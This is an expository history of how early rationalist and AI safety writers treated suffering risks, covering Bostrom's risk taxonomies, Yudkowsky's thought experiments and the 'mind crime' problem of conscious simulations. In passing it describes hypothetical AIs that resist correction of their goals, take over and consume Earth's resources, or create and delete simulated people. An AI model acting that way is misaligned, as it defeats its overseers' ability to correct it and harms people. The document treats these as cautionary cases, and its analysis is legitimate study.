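# Suffering risks in early rationalist and AI safety writing

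## The writers, the forums and the basic ideas

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. This definition follows the wiki entry *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Writers on the subject are mostly concerned with the far future. A civilization that spreads through space could contain many more minds than Earth ever has, some of them perhaps running on computers. If even a small share of those minds lived in misery, their suffering could far exceed all the suffering in history.

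The term "suffering risks" came into use in 2016 through an essay from the Foundational Research Institute, a small research group, but the worry is older. From about 2001, a loose circle of people on mailing lists and blogs argued about whether advanced AI or space colonization might lead to something worse than human extinction, and sometimes about whether anyone should discuss it in public.

### The forums

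The earliest of their venues was SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and other far-off technology. Its first email went out on February 6, 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community*. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was then twenty. He had argued on an older list, Extropians, that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know. SL4, short for "Shock Level Four", was for the most shocking material. An early member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that the main topic in those years was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, and whether it would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous and eventually convinced the member, though not everybody.

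SL4 limited which subjects could be discussed. When Yudkowsky (2002) announced its first live chat in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, he called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list. He moderated by topic again in 2010, with much more controversy, when he banned discussion of a thought experiment known as Roko's basilisk.

Yudkowsky grew frustrated with how the members of SL4 reasoned and mostly stopped posting there to work on AI. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he then decided he had to teach people to think better before they could help. He did much of that teaching on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman were among its early contributors, and in late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at length there how suddenly an AI might outgrow human control.

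Utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, had their own forum, Felicifia. Seth Baum opened it around the end of 2006, taking the name from Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures and pains, and Ryan Carey and Sasha Cooper launched a second version in 2008. EA Forum's *Felicifia* lists Shulman, Toby Ord and Brian Tomasik among the contributors. Contributors discussed the welfare of wild animals years before larger movements did. The forum stopped accepting new users in October 2014, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Felicifia*. Most of its users started from suffering and came to AI and space later, while the SL4 members had started from AI, and Shulman wrote for both groups.

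LessWrong opened in February 2009. Its first content was Yudkowsky's posts from Overcoming Bias, and some of its first users came from SL4. It became the main meeting place of what people now call the rationalist community. Activity peaked between 2011 and 2013, at more than 15,000 page views a day, and was lowest in 2016 and 2017. The site's best-known argument about s-risks took place in June 2017, when activity was near its lowest. A rebuilt version of the site went into open beta that September.

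The Effective Altruism Forum is the youngest of the five. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, using evidence and argument. Its forum began in 2014 with posts from an earlier group blog and moved to new software in 2018, according to EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Forum*.

### The writers

Besides SL4 and LessWrong, Yudkowsky in 2000 founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit for research on safe AI that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Bostrom, a philosopher, brought the term "existential risk" into use and founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, according to *Existential risk* by Bloom, Pace and colleagues. Tomasik began posting essays on utilitarianism and suffering to a personal website in June 2006 and left a job at Microsoft in October 2013 to do research, as dated in Timelines'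 *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. Shulman, a researcher, worked with both Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom's.

Wei Dai founded the "everything" mailing list in 1998 for people interested in the idea that all possible worlds are real. In a later message to the list, *everything-list and the Singularity*, Dai said that most of his online discussion now happened on LessWrong, where he had written a series of posts on decision theory. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, helped develop methods for training AI models on human preferences at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center.

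### Friendly AI and the paperclip maximizer

"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligent AI whose goals are good for humanity. The Singularity Institute's short introduction, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), proposes building a mind that wants the right things, in contrast to films where engineers use orders and safeguards to control a hostile machine. The institute held that if the AI ever wants to get around its safeguards, the project has already failed. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a design for a Friendly AI at book length.

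The introduction gives the example of a self-modifying AI whose one absolute goal is to paint cars green. When the factory switches to red, the AI predicts that with a new goal it would paint cars red. That would be a failure by its current goal, so it resists the change. The proposed remedy was for the AI to treat its goals as probable rather than certain, much like beliefs it got from its programmers, so that a correction from them counts as new information.

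In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) used the same reasoning to reach a hopeful conclusion, that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will not deliberately stop being friendly. Similarly, a person who wants to become someone who will hurt you was never your friend. But the same reasoning implies that a superintelligence with a bad goal will not deliberately give it up, which is a large part of why these writers expected a mistake in the first very powerful AI to be permanent.

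Bostrom's example of a bad goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. A well-meaning team makes an error in the goal system, and the AI converts the Earth, then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Yudkowsky had mentioned an AI devoted to paperclips on the Extropians list in March 2003, a few months before Bostrom presented the paper, and it is unclear who thought of it first. In Bostrom's version, the programmers specify the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a case where the programmers aim at something else and the AI's internal processes produce a goal that looks random to humans. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* now uses this reading.

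Either way, the paperclip maximizer bears people no malice. It kills them because it uses up the resources they need to live. In discussions of s-risks it came to serve as a kind of zero point: a universe of paperclips is worthless, but in the simple version nothing in it suffers, so one can ask whether some other failure would be better or worse. Yudkowsky later used "hyperexistential risk" for an AI outcome worse than everyone being killed quickly and the universe filled with paperclips. (Tomasik, among others, doubted that the maximizer's own factories and computers would be free of suffering.)

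### Existential risk and s-risk

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover. An existential risk is one that is global and terminal. Its outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition matters a great deal here, because it takes in futures where people survive. Bostrom's four categories were these:

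- **Bangs:** intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster.
- **Crunches:** human life continues but never develops into anything beyond its present form.
- **Shrieks:** a more advanced civilization arises but realizes only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers:** an advanced civilization gradually loses the things we value.

Bostrom also noted that the first category assumes being alive is no worse than not existing. He wrote that if Schopenhauer was right that nonexistence is better, humanity's voluntary extinction should not count as an existential disaster.

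In September 2016 David Althaus and Lukas Gloor of the Foundational Research Institute objected, in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, that the definition lumps together extinction and futures full of suffering. They defined s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", meaning amounts large relative to the future suffering one should expect and could still influence. The LessWrong definition compares with past suffering instead, which makes it easier to apply. If the future will hold immense suffering anyway, an event could add more suffering than Earth's whole history has contained, and so meet the LessWrong definition, but still be too small to meet the 2016 one.

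Althaus and Gloor gave an example of an s-risk that is not an existential risk. In a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy individuals, some event creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. The unhappy beings outnumber all the people who have ever lived, roughly a hundred billion, by about a hundred trillion to one, but they make up only about one in ten billion of that future's population. Civilization has still flourished on a vast scale, so the event has not drastically curtailed its potential. Althaus and Gloor allowed that it falls short of that potential in a weak sense, since the 10²⁵ could have been happy too.

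The LessWrong entry, by contrast, counts s-risks as a kind of existential risk. That is right for an s-risk bad enough to replace a good future, such as a universe filled with severe suffering, but it does not fit the case of 10²⁵ and 10³⁵. It therefore seems better to say that the two categories overlap. Many existential risks are also not s-risks. For example, an asteroid that killed everyone would create no astronomical suffering.

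Extinction is a separate matter again, as the entry's own examples of misaligned AI make clear:

| | Humans go extinct | Humans survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Astronomical suffering | The AI wipes out humans and simulates many suffering alien civilizations | The AI fills the universe with experiences of severe suffering |
| No astronomical suffering | The AI wipes out humans | The AI keeps humans as "pets", limiting their growth without causing immense suffering |

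### Negative utilitarianism and its relatives

Classical utilitarians put happiness and suffering on one scale and add them up. Negative utilitarians hold that one should minimize suffering, and give little or no weight to adding happiness. The strict form of the view puts most people off because it ranks an empty universe, which contains no suffering, above any universe in which somebody suffers, however well everyone else is doing.

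Suffering-focused ethics is the wider family of moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. Some people in it hold that happiness can make up for a headache, but that no amount of it can make up for the worst torture. Others think happiness can always outweigh suffering, but that it takes a great deal of happiness to do so. Some views hold that it is wrong to create a miserable being but not wrong to leave a happy one uncreated. A person can also care about justice or knowledge and still think that extreme suffering comes first.

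In this literature, the exchange rate is how much happiness a person thinks is needed to outweigh a given amount of suffering. If a future contains happiness H and suffering S, someone with an exchange rate of r will consider it good on balance if H/S is greater than r. In the example with 10³⁵ happy and 10²⁵ unhappy beings, H/S is ten billion if all of them feel equally strongly. A classical utilitarian, with an r of 1, will call that future wonderful. Someone with an r above ten billion will call it bad, and so will someone who thinks no happiness could compensate for suffering. But all of them should agree that the future would be better without the 10²⁵ unhappy beings.

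A person can care about s-risks without being a negative utilitarian, and the case for doing so is stronger when suffering would replace happiness rather than exist alongside it. Suppose that the future will hold 10³⁵ happy beings if nothing goes wrong. For a classical utilitarian, extinction would lose all of that happiness. A future with 10³⁵ beings as miserable as the others would have been happy is twice as great a loss, because total welfare would be as far below zero as it would otherwise have been above it. If the two disasters were equally likely and equally easy to prevent, a classical utilitarian should work on preventing the second.

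Extinction and misery on that scale may well not be equally likely. If such misery were a hundred times less probable than extinction, the classical utilitarian would go back to preventing extinction, while someone with an exchange rate of 1,000 would not. Much of the disagreement between s-risk writers and their critics is therefore about probabilities and what anyone can do now, as well as ethics. Althaus and Gloor conceded that actors who cared about both happiness and suffering could probably do more to create happiness than to prevent suffering. But they argued that few people were working on s-risks, and that steering away from the worst futures "could arguably be easier" than hitting a very good one, though they did not estimate how much easier. They also argued from moral uncertainty that a person who gives suffering-focused views some chance of being right has a reason to put some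 effort into s-risks.

### The ten cases in outline

| Years | Case |
| --- | --- |
| 2001–2013 | Bostrom and Yudkowsky write about outcomes worse than extinction |
| 2008–2014 | Both consider the harm an AI could do to conscious people simulated inside it |
| 2006–2013 | Tomasik argues that space colonization would multiply suffering |
| From about 2012 | Shulman questions whether future suffering would outweigh future happiness |
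| 2010–2015 | Roko posts the basilisk on LessWrong on July 23, 2010, and Yudkowsky bans the topic |
| Mainly 2017–2020 | Writers argue that an almost friendly AI could be worse than an indifferent one |
| 2013–2017 | The Foundational Research Institute forms and gives s-risks their name |
| June 2017 | LessWrong users debate s-risks after a talk by Max Daniel |
| From the mid-2010s | Suffering-focused writers and their critics agree to cooperate, over some objections |
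| 2018–2026 | The institute, known from 2020 as the Center on Long-Term Risk, turns to research on conflict and cooperation between AI systems |

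## Outcomes worse than extinction in Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's early work, 2001 to 2013

Writers on s-risks later complained that the early literature on AI and existential risk had treated extinction as the worst possible outcome and mentioned suffering only in passing. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who wrote much of that literature, both gave some thought to outcomes worse than extinction, Bostrom in brackets and footnotes and Yudkowsky mainly in thought experiments and fiction. But they mostly left such outcomes out of their calculations and rules of thumb.

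### Pain as something a Friendly AI would end

In the opening pages of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky described the stakes as symmetrical. Success could have "arbitrarily large" positive consequences, depending on how powerful the AI is, and failure could have equally large negative ones. Both grow the farther one looks into the future. On its face, this allows for outcomes much worse than extinction, but it could also refer only to the loss of a good future. If the value of a good future could be arbitrarily large, missing it would be an arbitrarily large loss even if nobody suffered.

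Yudkowsky's example of failure fits the idea of loss better. In it, someone asks an AI to solve a hard mathematical problem, and the AI turns the solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. Bostrom used nearly the same example in 2002, citing a draft of Yudkowsky's book.

Suffering appears in these pages as something a Friendly AI would remove. Yudkowsky's usual short summary of what such an AI should achieve included "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". In the 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky had already named torture chambers, disease and world hunger among the reasons for wanting superintelligence soon. In these early writings, suffering is mostly a problem of the present world that a successful AI would end, while a failed AI would kill people.

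Yudkowsky's view of AI motives is probably part of the reason. He argues in much of the book against expecting an AI to have human drives such as selfishness or a wish to retaliate, an expectation common in films and on mailing lists like SL4. An AI that keeps people alive in order to hurt them looks like another case of assigning human motives to a machine. But s-risk writers later argued that an AI without malice could still cause suffering as a by-product of pursuing some other goal.

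### The egoistical upload

Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks contains a more definite statement under "shrieks", its category for advanced but very narrow futures. Bostrom's main example is an upload, a human mind copied from a brain into a computer. The copy can run faster than the original and add hardware, and each improved version is better at designing the next. If this happens suddenly enough, one upload becomes superhuman while everybody else stays roughly the same, and it may stop anyone else from uploading. The world would then reflect the preferences of a single egoist, which, Bostrom added in brackets, "in a worst case scenario would be worse than worthless".

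Bostrom did not describe what such a world would contain. In his next sentence, he returned to how little of the possible good it would realize.

In Bostrom's short entry on flawed superintelligence, a badly programmed AI takes over and carries out its faulty goals. Moore (2016), in a popular summary of the paper, took this to mean that a computer would rule over a miserable humanity forever, and compared it to Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer keeps the last few people alive to torment them. Bostrom did not mention misery, and left open whether the faulty goals would lead to that or to a world that was merely dull.

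### Astronomical waste

Bostrom's next paper on the subject, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), estimated how many potential lives are lost while humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars. Each could power around 10⁴² computer operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes perhaps 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could therefore support 10³⁸ simulated minds at once, so each century of delay loses roughly 10³⁸ human lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. If only biological humans are counted, at ten billion per star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

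Bostrom took this as a reason to prioritize safety over the speed of technological development. Galaxies last for billions of years, while nothing done now is likely to change the date of colonization by more than years or decades. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of over ten million years. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians could replace "maximize expected aggregate utility" with a simpler maxim, "Minimize existential risk!"

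All of this depends on the future lives being good, which Bostrom acknowledged but called a weak assumption. He reasoned that people commonly suppose most lives are worth living even now, and that a civilization able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least minimally favorable conditions. But a civilization able to provide good conditions might not do so, just as humans today could treat farm animals far better than they do.

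Some people also need a stronger version of the assumption than others. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the future population suffers as intensely as the rest are happy. For someone with an exchange rate of *r*, the future is good on balance only if *f* is less than 1/(1 + *r*). That limit is half the population when *r* is 1, and about one person in a thousand when *r* is 1,000. On Bostrom's larger estimate, one in a thousand would be 10³⁵ miserable lives every century. Tomasik and Shulman later argued about whether to expect the fraction who suffer to be above or below such limits.

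Bostrom's calculation also does not fully match his definition of existential risk. Under the definition, a colonized universe full of misery would count as a disaster. But the calculation is about the probability of "eventual colonization", which a miserable civilization could still achieve.

Bostrom then considered people who care only about those who are alive now or will exist anyway. He argued that some people alive today might survive to enjoy billions of subjective years "under fantastically favorable conditions", so even a 1% chance of this could be enormously valuable to them. In the paper, he did not consider how the possibility of billions of years under terrible conditions would change this calculation.

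### The grid and its "hellish" column

Bostrom's best-known treatment of the worst outcomes is a diagram that sorts risks by scope (how many people they affect) and severity (how badly). Probability would be a third dimension. There are three main versions, with the brackets and the question mark as they stand in the originals:

| Version | Scope, smallest to largest | Severity, mildest to worst |
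| --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 | personal, local, global | endurable, terminal |
| 2008 | personal, local, global, trans-generational, (cosmic?) | imperceptible, endurable, terminal, (hellish) |
| 2013 | personal, local, global, trans-generational, pan-generational, (cosmic) | imperceptible, endurable, crushing, (hellish) |

In 2002, Bostrom classified risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, a genocide is local and terminal, and existential risks are global and terminal. "Terminal" covered more than death, and Bostrom gave the examples of a lifetime prison sentence for one person and permanent enslavement for a group. The classification therefore put death and lifelong slavery in the same category, with no category for anything worse.

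The bracketed values came six years later, in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) noted that many theories of value allow for states worse than death, and suggested extending the diagram to the right to include them. Their examples were permanent and extreme forms of slavery or mind control. This moved slavery, at least in its worst forms, out of the box it had shared with death. In another chapter, the economist Bryan Caplan suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more.

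In the 2013 version, published in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom replaced "terminal" with "crushing" and added a row, "pan-generational", for risks to all or almost all future generations. He defined existential risks as those at least crushing in severity and at least pan-generational in scope. A footnote explains the bracketed terms. Severity is "hellish" when people end up in a state much worse than nonexistence, and the example this time is a horrible incurable disease. The footnote ends, "We will not explore these conceptual possibilities in this paper."

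In Bostrom's grid, a risk has cosmic scope if it would destroy the ability of our whole reachable part of the universe to produce intelligent or self-aware beings. A particle accelerator accident that destroyed space itself might do this. A universe crowded with suffering minds would be full of self-aware beings, so the grid, read literally, puts it one row lower, as a pan-generational and hellish risk. Max Daniel's 2017 talk on s-risks placed them roughly in the far corner, where "cosmic" meets "hellish", which would be natural if "cosmic" referred to the amount of suffering.

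Some s-risks would be even lower in scope on Bostrom's grid. In Althaus and Gloor's example, the 10²⁵ beings who suffer are a tiny minority of the population, and a risk to a distinct group has "local" scope, however many members the group has. So s-risks take up much of the hellish column, wherever the absolute number of victims is large enough.

Part of the problem is that the scope axis measures both space and time. *A New Typology of Risks*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies about the 2008 grid, points out that personal, local and global scope are about space, while trans-generational scope is about time. This matters even more for suffering in computers. Bostrom observed in 2013 that a software mind can live through the same subjective time on a slow computer over a long period or on a fast one over a short period. In principle, an astronomical amount of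 suffering could therefore occur within one human generation, and an axis that counts generations would miss it.

Later writers made little use of the empty column. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger published a classification by scope and severity in 2018, but according to Goff (2025) they discussed s-risks only in the text and left them out of the figure. Later writers made more use of the word "hellish". In *Hellish existential catastrophe*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pablo, Gertler and Leo use the term for a catastrophe that both destroys humanity's long-term potential and creates negative value on an astronomical scale. Because a catastrophe must do both to qualify, the term excludes cases like Althaus and Gloor's.

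### Torture, dust specks and very large numbers

While Bostrom was working on classifications, Yudkowsky was writing on Overcoming Bias, where some of the most argued-over posts were about suffering in enormous quantities. In "Torture vs. Dust Specks", from October 2007, he asked readers to choose between one person enduring fifty years of horrible torture and 3^^^3 people each getting a barely noticeable dust speck in the eye.

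The number uses a notation invented by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, in which each extra arrow means repeating the operation before it:

- 3^3 is ordinary exponentiation, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
- 3^^3 is a tower of three 3s, 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3^^^3 is 3^^(3^^3), a tower of 3s that is 7,625,597,484,987 levels high.

A tower four levels high gives a number with more than three trillion digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about eighty digits.

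If harms add up, the answer has to be torture. Fifty years is about 1.6 billion seconds. Suppose a speck is only as bad as a trillionth of a trillionth of a second of torture. Then about 10³³ specks are as bad as the fifty years, and 10³³ is far smaller than 3^^^3. Robin Hanson wrote in the comments that torture was the obvious answer and was surprised that nobody else had said so. Yudkowsky also chose torture in a later post, "Circular Altruism".

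Many readers chose the specks and stayed with that choice. The usual argument against it starts from the premise that a million people enduring slightly milder torture is worse than one person enduring the original. Repeating the step, each time with a million times as many people and a slightly milder harm, eventually leads to dust specks. Anyone who prefers the specks has to say which step fails, and every candidate looks arbitrary. Defenders of the specks can reply that a sharp line somewhere is easier to believe than the conclusion, or deny that harms to different people add up in this way, since nobody who gets a speck has a serious complaint.

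The post compared two kinds of suffering and left out happiness, so it does not separate classical from negative utilitarians. Anyone who simply adds up suffering will choose torture under either theory. The people most likely to choose specks think that no number of minor harms can outweigh extreme suffering, a common view within suffering-focused ethics. The post got readers used to multiplying suffering by vast numbers, but it also trained some of them to reject an intuition that many s-risk writers rely on.

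"Pascal's Mugging", also from October 2007, was about probability. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people, with four arrows this time. The story is absurd, so the natural response is to give it a tiny probability. One standard method halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra binary digit in its shortest description, but 3^^^^3 has a very short description. Even if the story needed a thousand digits, and so got a probability of one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, multiplying by 3^^^^3 deaths would leave an expected loss far greater than any good five dollars could otherwise do. By this calculation, you should pay the stranger and anyone else who makes the same threat.

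Yudkowsky would not have paid the mugger, but he presented the case as an unsolved problem. Hanson proposed that the probability of being in a position to decide the fate of 3^^^^3 others should shrink as that number grows, because very few people can ever be in such a position. In 2009 Bostrom published a version in the journal *Analysis* in which the mugger promises an immense number of happy days instead of threatening anyone. The problem is the same for deaths, happy days or torture, so critics can raise it against any argument that multiplies a small probability by an astronomical stake. In his 2013 case for reducing existential risk, Bostrom considers reductions as small as a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, and notes that extremely small chances raise unresolved issues. People who want to prevent s-risks face the same difficulty unless they can argue that the probabilities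 are not tiny.

Torture became such a common example in this kind of writing that by 2010 LessWrong users were joking about it. One explained that it was a convenient stand-in for anything a person would very strongly want to avoid. That seems right about most of these posts, which used torture as a measure of how bad an outcome was without predicting that anyone would suffer it.

### *Three Worlds Collide*

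Yudkowsky's longest treatment of mass suffering in these years is *Three Worlds Collide*, a work of fiction published on Overcoming Bias in early 2009. In the story, a human starship meets the Babyeaters, an alien species that eats most of its own children. The children are conscious, and they die slowly and in pain. The Babyeaters consider eating them the heart of morality, much as humans regard kindness, so no argument will persuade them to stop, and the crew must decide whether to force them.

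Before they can act, a third and much more powerful species arrives, the Super Happy People, who abolished pain among themselves long ago. They are as horrified by human suffering, especially that of children, as the humans are by the Babyeaters. As a compromise, they propose to change the Babyeaters so that they eat their young only before consciousness develops, and to change humans so that they no longer feel pain or embarrassment. In exchange, humans and Super Happy People will each take on some of the others' values, including a taste for eating infants that are not yet conscious.

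The story has two endings. In one, humanity accepts the change. In the one Yudkowsky labeled the "true ending", the crew blow up an inhabited star system to cut the Super Happy People off from the rest of human space, killing billions of people so that the others can stay as they are. In both endings, the Super Happy People end the Babyeater children's suffering.

Yudkowsky could picture suffering on the scale of a civilization, and wrote a story in which decent people feel they must stop it. Yet the "true" ending runs against suffering-focused ethics. The humans refuse an end to pain in order to keep other things they value, and billions of people die as a result. Someone who gave priority to preventing suffering would probably prefer the other ending. In an essay the same winter, Yudkowsky defended the related idea that human value has many parts and that a future missing just one of them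 could be worthless. The danger in the story also differs from most s-risks, because the Babyeaters' suffering already exists when the humans find it, and the humans don't have to worry that their own technology will create it.

### Was extinction the worst case?

The best evidence for the complaint comes from Bostrom's decision rules. In 2002 Bostrom proposed "maxipok", which means maximizing the probability of an okay outcome, defined as any outcome without an existential disaster. He contrasted it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. He argued that some existential risk will always remain, so maximin would require us to choose whatever is best on the assumption that extinction is coming, and we should all start partying. That conclusion follows only if extinction is the worst case. If the worst case is a universe of torment, maximin would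 require us to do whatever makes that universe less terrible, and it might even favor extinction. Bostrom repeated the argument in a 2013 paper, even though a footnote in that paper describes states much worse than nonexistence.

Maxipok has a related weakness, since it treats all existential disasters as equally bad. For example, an okay future might have a value of 1, extinction 0, and a future of astronomical misery −1. One policy gives a 90% chance of an okay future and a 10% chance of extinction. A second gives a 91% chance of an okay future, a 4% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of misery. Under maxipok, the second policy is better because it makes an okay future more likely. But its expected value is 0.91 − 0.05 = 0.86, against 0.90 for the first, so even a classical utilitarian should disagree with the rule here. Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb. It remains a good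 one if misery on that scale is very improbable or if the same actions prevent both kinds of disaster, but he did not argue for either condition.

The 2013 paper also had a category that naturally fits astronomical suffering, but Bostrom gave no example of it there. He had replaced bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. In a flawed realization, humanity gains close to the greatest possible control over nature but realizes only a small part of the value it could have. Bostrom's examples include wealthy machines that lack consciousness, minds "far less happy than they could have been", and a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, none of which is an s-risk. A universe of torment would also be a flawed realization, though "a small part of the value" describes it poorly.

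But there is good evidence, most of it in the same paper, that Bostrom did not consider extinction the worst possible outcome. He complained that most discussion of existential risk had been about extinction alone, and insisted that the other three classes were comparably serious. He denied that an existential catastrophe is bad by definition, and said one could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen. In a note, he added that humanity should ideally gain the means to commit collective euthanasia, in the fairly unlikely case that long and careful deliberation showed a quick end to be better than going on. In another note, he allowed that a technologically mature humanity that failed to help suffering wild animals might count as a flawed realization.

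Bostrom and Yudkowsky also extended moral concern beyond humans. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky 2011), a draft for a Cambridge handbook, distinguished the problem of keeping machines from harming humans "and other morally relevant beings" from the question of the machines' own moral status. Yudkowsky had already written about a case that raises both problems, in which an AI models people in such detail that the models are conscious.

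## People simulated inside an AI: nonperson predicates and mind crime, 2008 to 2014

In December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI trying to understand the people around it might create people inside itself and delete them when it no longer needed them. The AI could do enormous harm this way without affecting anything outside its own computer. Bostrom later named this kind of harm "mind crime".

### How a prediction could become a person

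Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* notes that astronomers' predictions improved as their models came to resemble the planets more closely. Early astronomers predicted the planets' movements with cycles and epicycles, which looked little like the real solar system. Later astronomers used laws of gravity to follow a simplified Uranus from moment to moment, so accurately that unexplained deviations in its orbit led them to Neptune. *Mindcrime*, an article on Arbital, an explanatory website to which Yudkowsky contributed, uses an airplane as its example. A rough model needs only the plane's shape, mass and engine power, but a model good enough for engineers has to simulate the air flowing over the wings.

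An AI that works around humans will look for models that predict their behavior, including what they say about their own consciousness. The most accurate model of Yudkowsky might answer "yes" when asked if it is conscious, for much the same reason that he would. Yudkowsky had earlier argued against the possibility of "zombies", beings that work exactly as conscious people do but feel nothing. Anyone who accepts that argument should worry that the model also feels something and is a person, even if it is not a copy of Yudkowsky.

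The numbers could be large because an AI searching for the best model of a person might try millions or trillions of hypotheses and discard the ones that fail. If those hypotheses are people, discarding them would kill them.

Yudkowsky argued that a fairly young AI could create a conscious model of its programmers before it understood the problem, because the human mind may not be the simplest kind that can be conscious. This was his reply to readers who might say that an AI clever enough to simulate a person would be clever enough to avoid doing so. He also asked how anyone could know that such a model would be too abstract to be conscious. He accepted that a good enough future might outweigh the deaths of these simulated people, but thought that anyone who would balk at killing a million people with a nuclear weapon should balk at causing these deaths too.

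The weakest step in the argument is from accurate prediction to detailed simulation. A life insurer can predict death rates without simulating a single customer. Yudkowsky conceded part of this in a longer page on mindcrime that he later wrote for Arbital, now hosted by LessWrong. He wrote that a very advanced AI might handle many possible versions of a person together, as a probability distribution, without running any of them in full. But he thought that even this calculation might contain enough of a person to be conscious. Bostrom also left open how well anyone could predict a humanlike being without simulating its brain in conscious detail. The argument therefore shows how the harm could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

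### A test that may err in only one direction

As a remedy, Yudkowsky proposed a "nonperson predicate", a test that returns 0 for "definitely not a person" and 1 for "don't know". The test must return 1 for every person but may return either answer for anything else. The AI may run any computation that gets a 0. Researchers could build such a test without a complete theory of consciousness, because they would only need to know enough to recognize some computations that certainly lack it.

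Suppose that an AI has a million candidate models of one of its programmers and that, unknown to anyone, 1,000 of them would be people if it ran them. Test A clears 900,000 models and returns "don't know" for the other 100,000, including all 1,000 people. The AI therefore can't use 99,000 harmless models, and its predictions may be slower or less accurate. Test B returns "don't know" for exactly 1,000 models, but ten of those are harmless, so it has cleared ten people. Test B makes only 20 errors, but only Test A qualifies as a nonperson predicate, because it never clears a person. An AI that relied on Test B for a million such questions a day would create and delete ten million people a day.

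Programmers could also combine several tests and let the AI run any model that at least one of them clears. If none of the tests ever clears a model that is a person, the combination won't either, and each new test gives the AI more models to use. Yudkowsky hoped that quick, simple tests would clear most computations, so that the AI would need subtler tests only when modeling people. One reader asked whether the AI should forget about the models it could not clear. Another replied that the AI only had to avoid running them and could still reason about them abstractly. Yudkowsky agreed that the distinction was important.

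He also wanted to use such a test on the AI itself. He argued that the first superintelligence should not be a person, because programmers can make a nonsentient program sentient later but cannot undo the creation of a person.

### Why nobody built one

Yudkowsky admitted that he had no nontrivial nonperson predicate. Trivial ones are easy to find, such as a test that always returns "don't know" or one that clears only rocks, the example in *Nonperson predicate* (Yudkowsky, 2015). Neither test will ever clear a person, but an AI that could run only what they clear would be useless.

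A useful test has to clear some complicated programs, including some that predict people well, so its designers need to know at least one feature that every conscious process has. Readers of the 2008 post suggested a few such tests. One would clear any computation that does not keep feeding its results back into itself, such as one or two matrix multiplications. Another would clear anything that cannot learn, on the theory that it either is not sentient or is as likely to enjoy as to dislike whatever happens to it. Each test is only as safe as the theory behind it, and the second theory looks doubtful, since a person who temporarily could not learn would presumably still dislike being burned.

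Clearing whole categories of programs is also unsafe. Arbital gives the example of gravity. Even a simulation of orbiting bodies could in principle contain a person, because a big enough system of them could work as a computer, and that computer could run a person. This matters because the AI looks for the model that predicts people best, rather than choosing at random. If the test blocks the obvious models, the best one left may be a person in a form that the test fails to recognize.

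Robin Hanson asked why the programmers had to solve this problem themselves when a Friendly AI could do it for them. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would have to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious. For example, if the programmers asked it what humans would conclude about personhood after a thousand years of thought, it might simulate people thinking for a thousand years to find out. Bogdan Butnaru, a commenter on Arbital, noticed that a sufficiently complex test for personhood might itself create a person while analyzing a program, so someone would have to check the test before using it, and then check whatever they used to check it.

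Another option on Yudkowsky's list was to build a limited AI that models minds very simply or not at all. This would rule out a lot of ordinary work. He pointed out that even reading the directions on a toaster oven involves working out what their author meant.

### Mind crime in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) named the problem "mind crime" and brought it to a much larger audience. The book lists mind crime as one of three "malignant failure modes" for a powerful AI. In one of the other two, the AI fulfills its goal in a way its designers would hate, and in the other, it turns everything within reach into factories and computers. Mind crime happens inside the AI's own computations, which people do not normally think of as morally significant.

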